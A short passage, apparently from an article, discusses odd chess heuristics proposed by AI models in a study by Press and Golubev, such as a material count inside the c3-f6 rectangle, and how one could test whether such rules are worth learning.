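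Other motifs look stranger. One from GLM-5.2 counts only the pieces inside the rectangle from c3 to f6 and requires a lead of two points there. One from Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece, and holds if the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher. Press and Golubev don't report asking their titled players whether any of the ideas were new. A master could probably answer that for the rectangle rule in a few seconds. To find out whether the rule is worth knowing, researchers would have to teach it to some players and see whether they choose better moves than players who never learned it.
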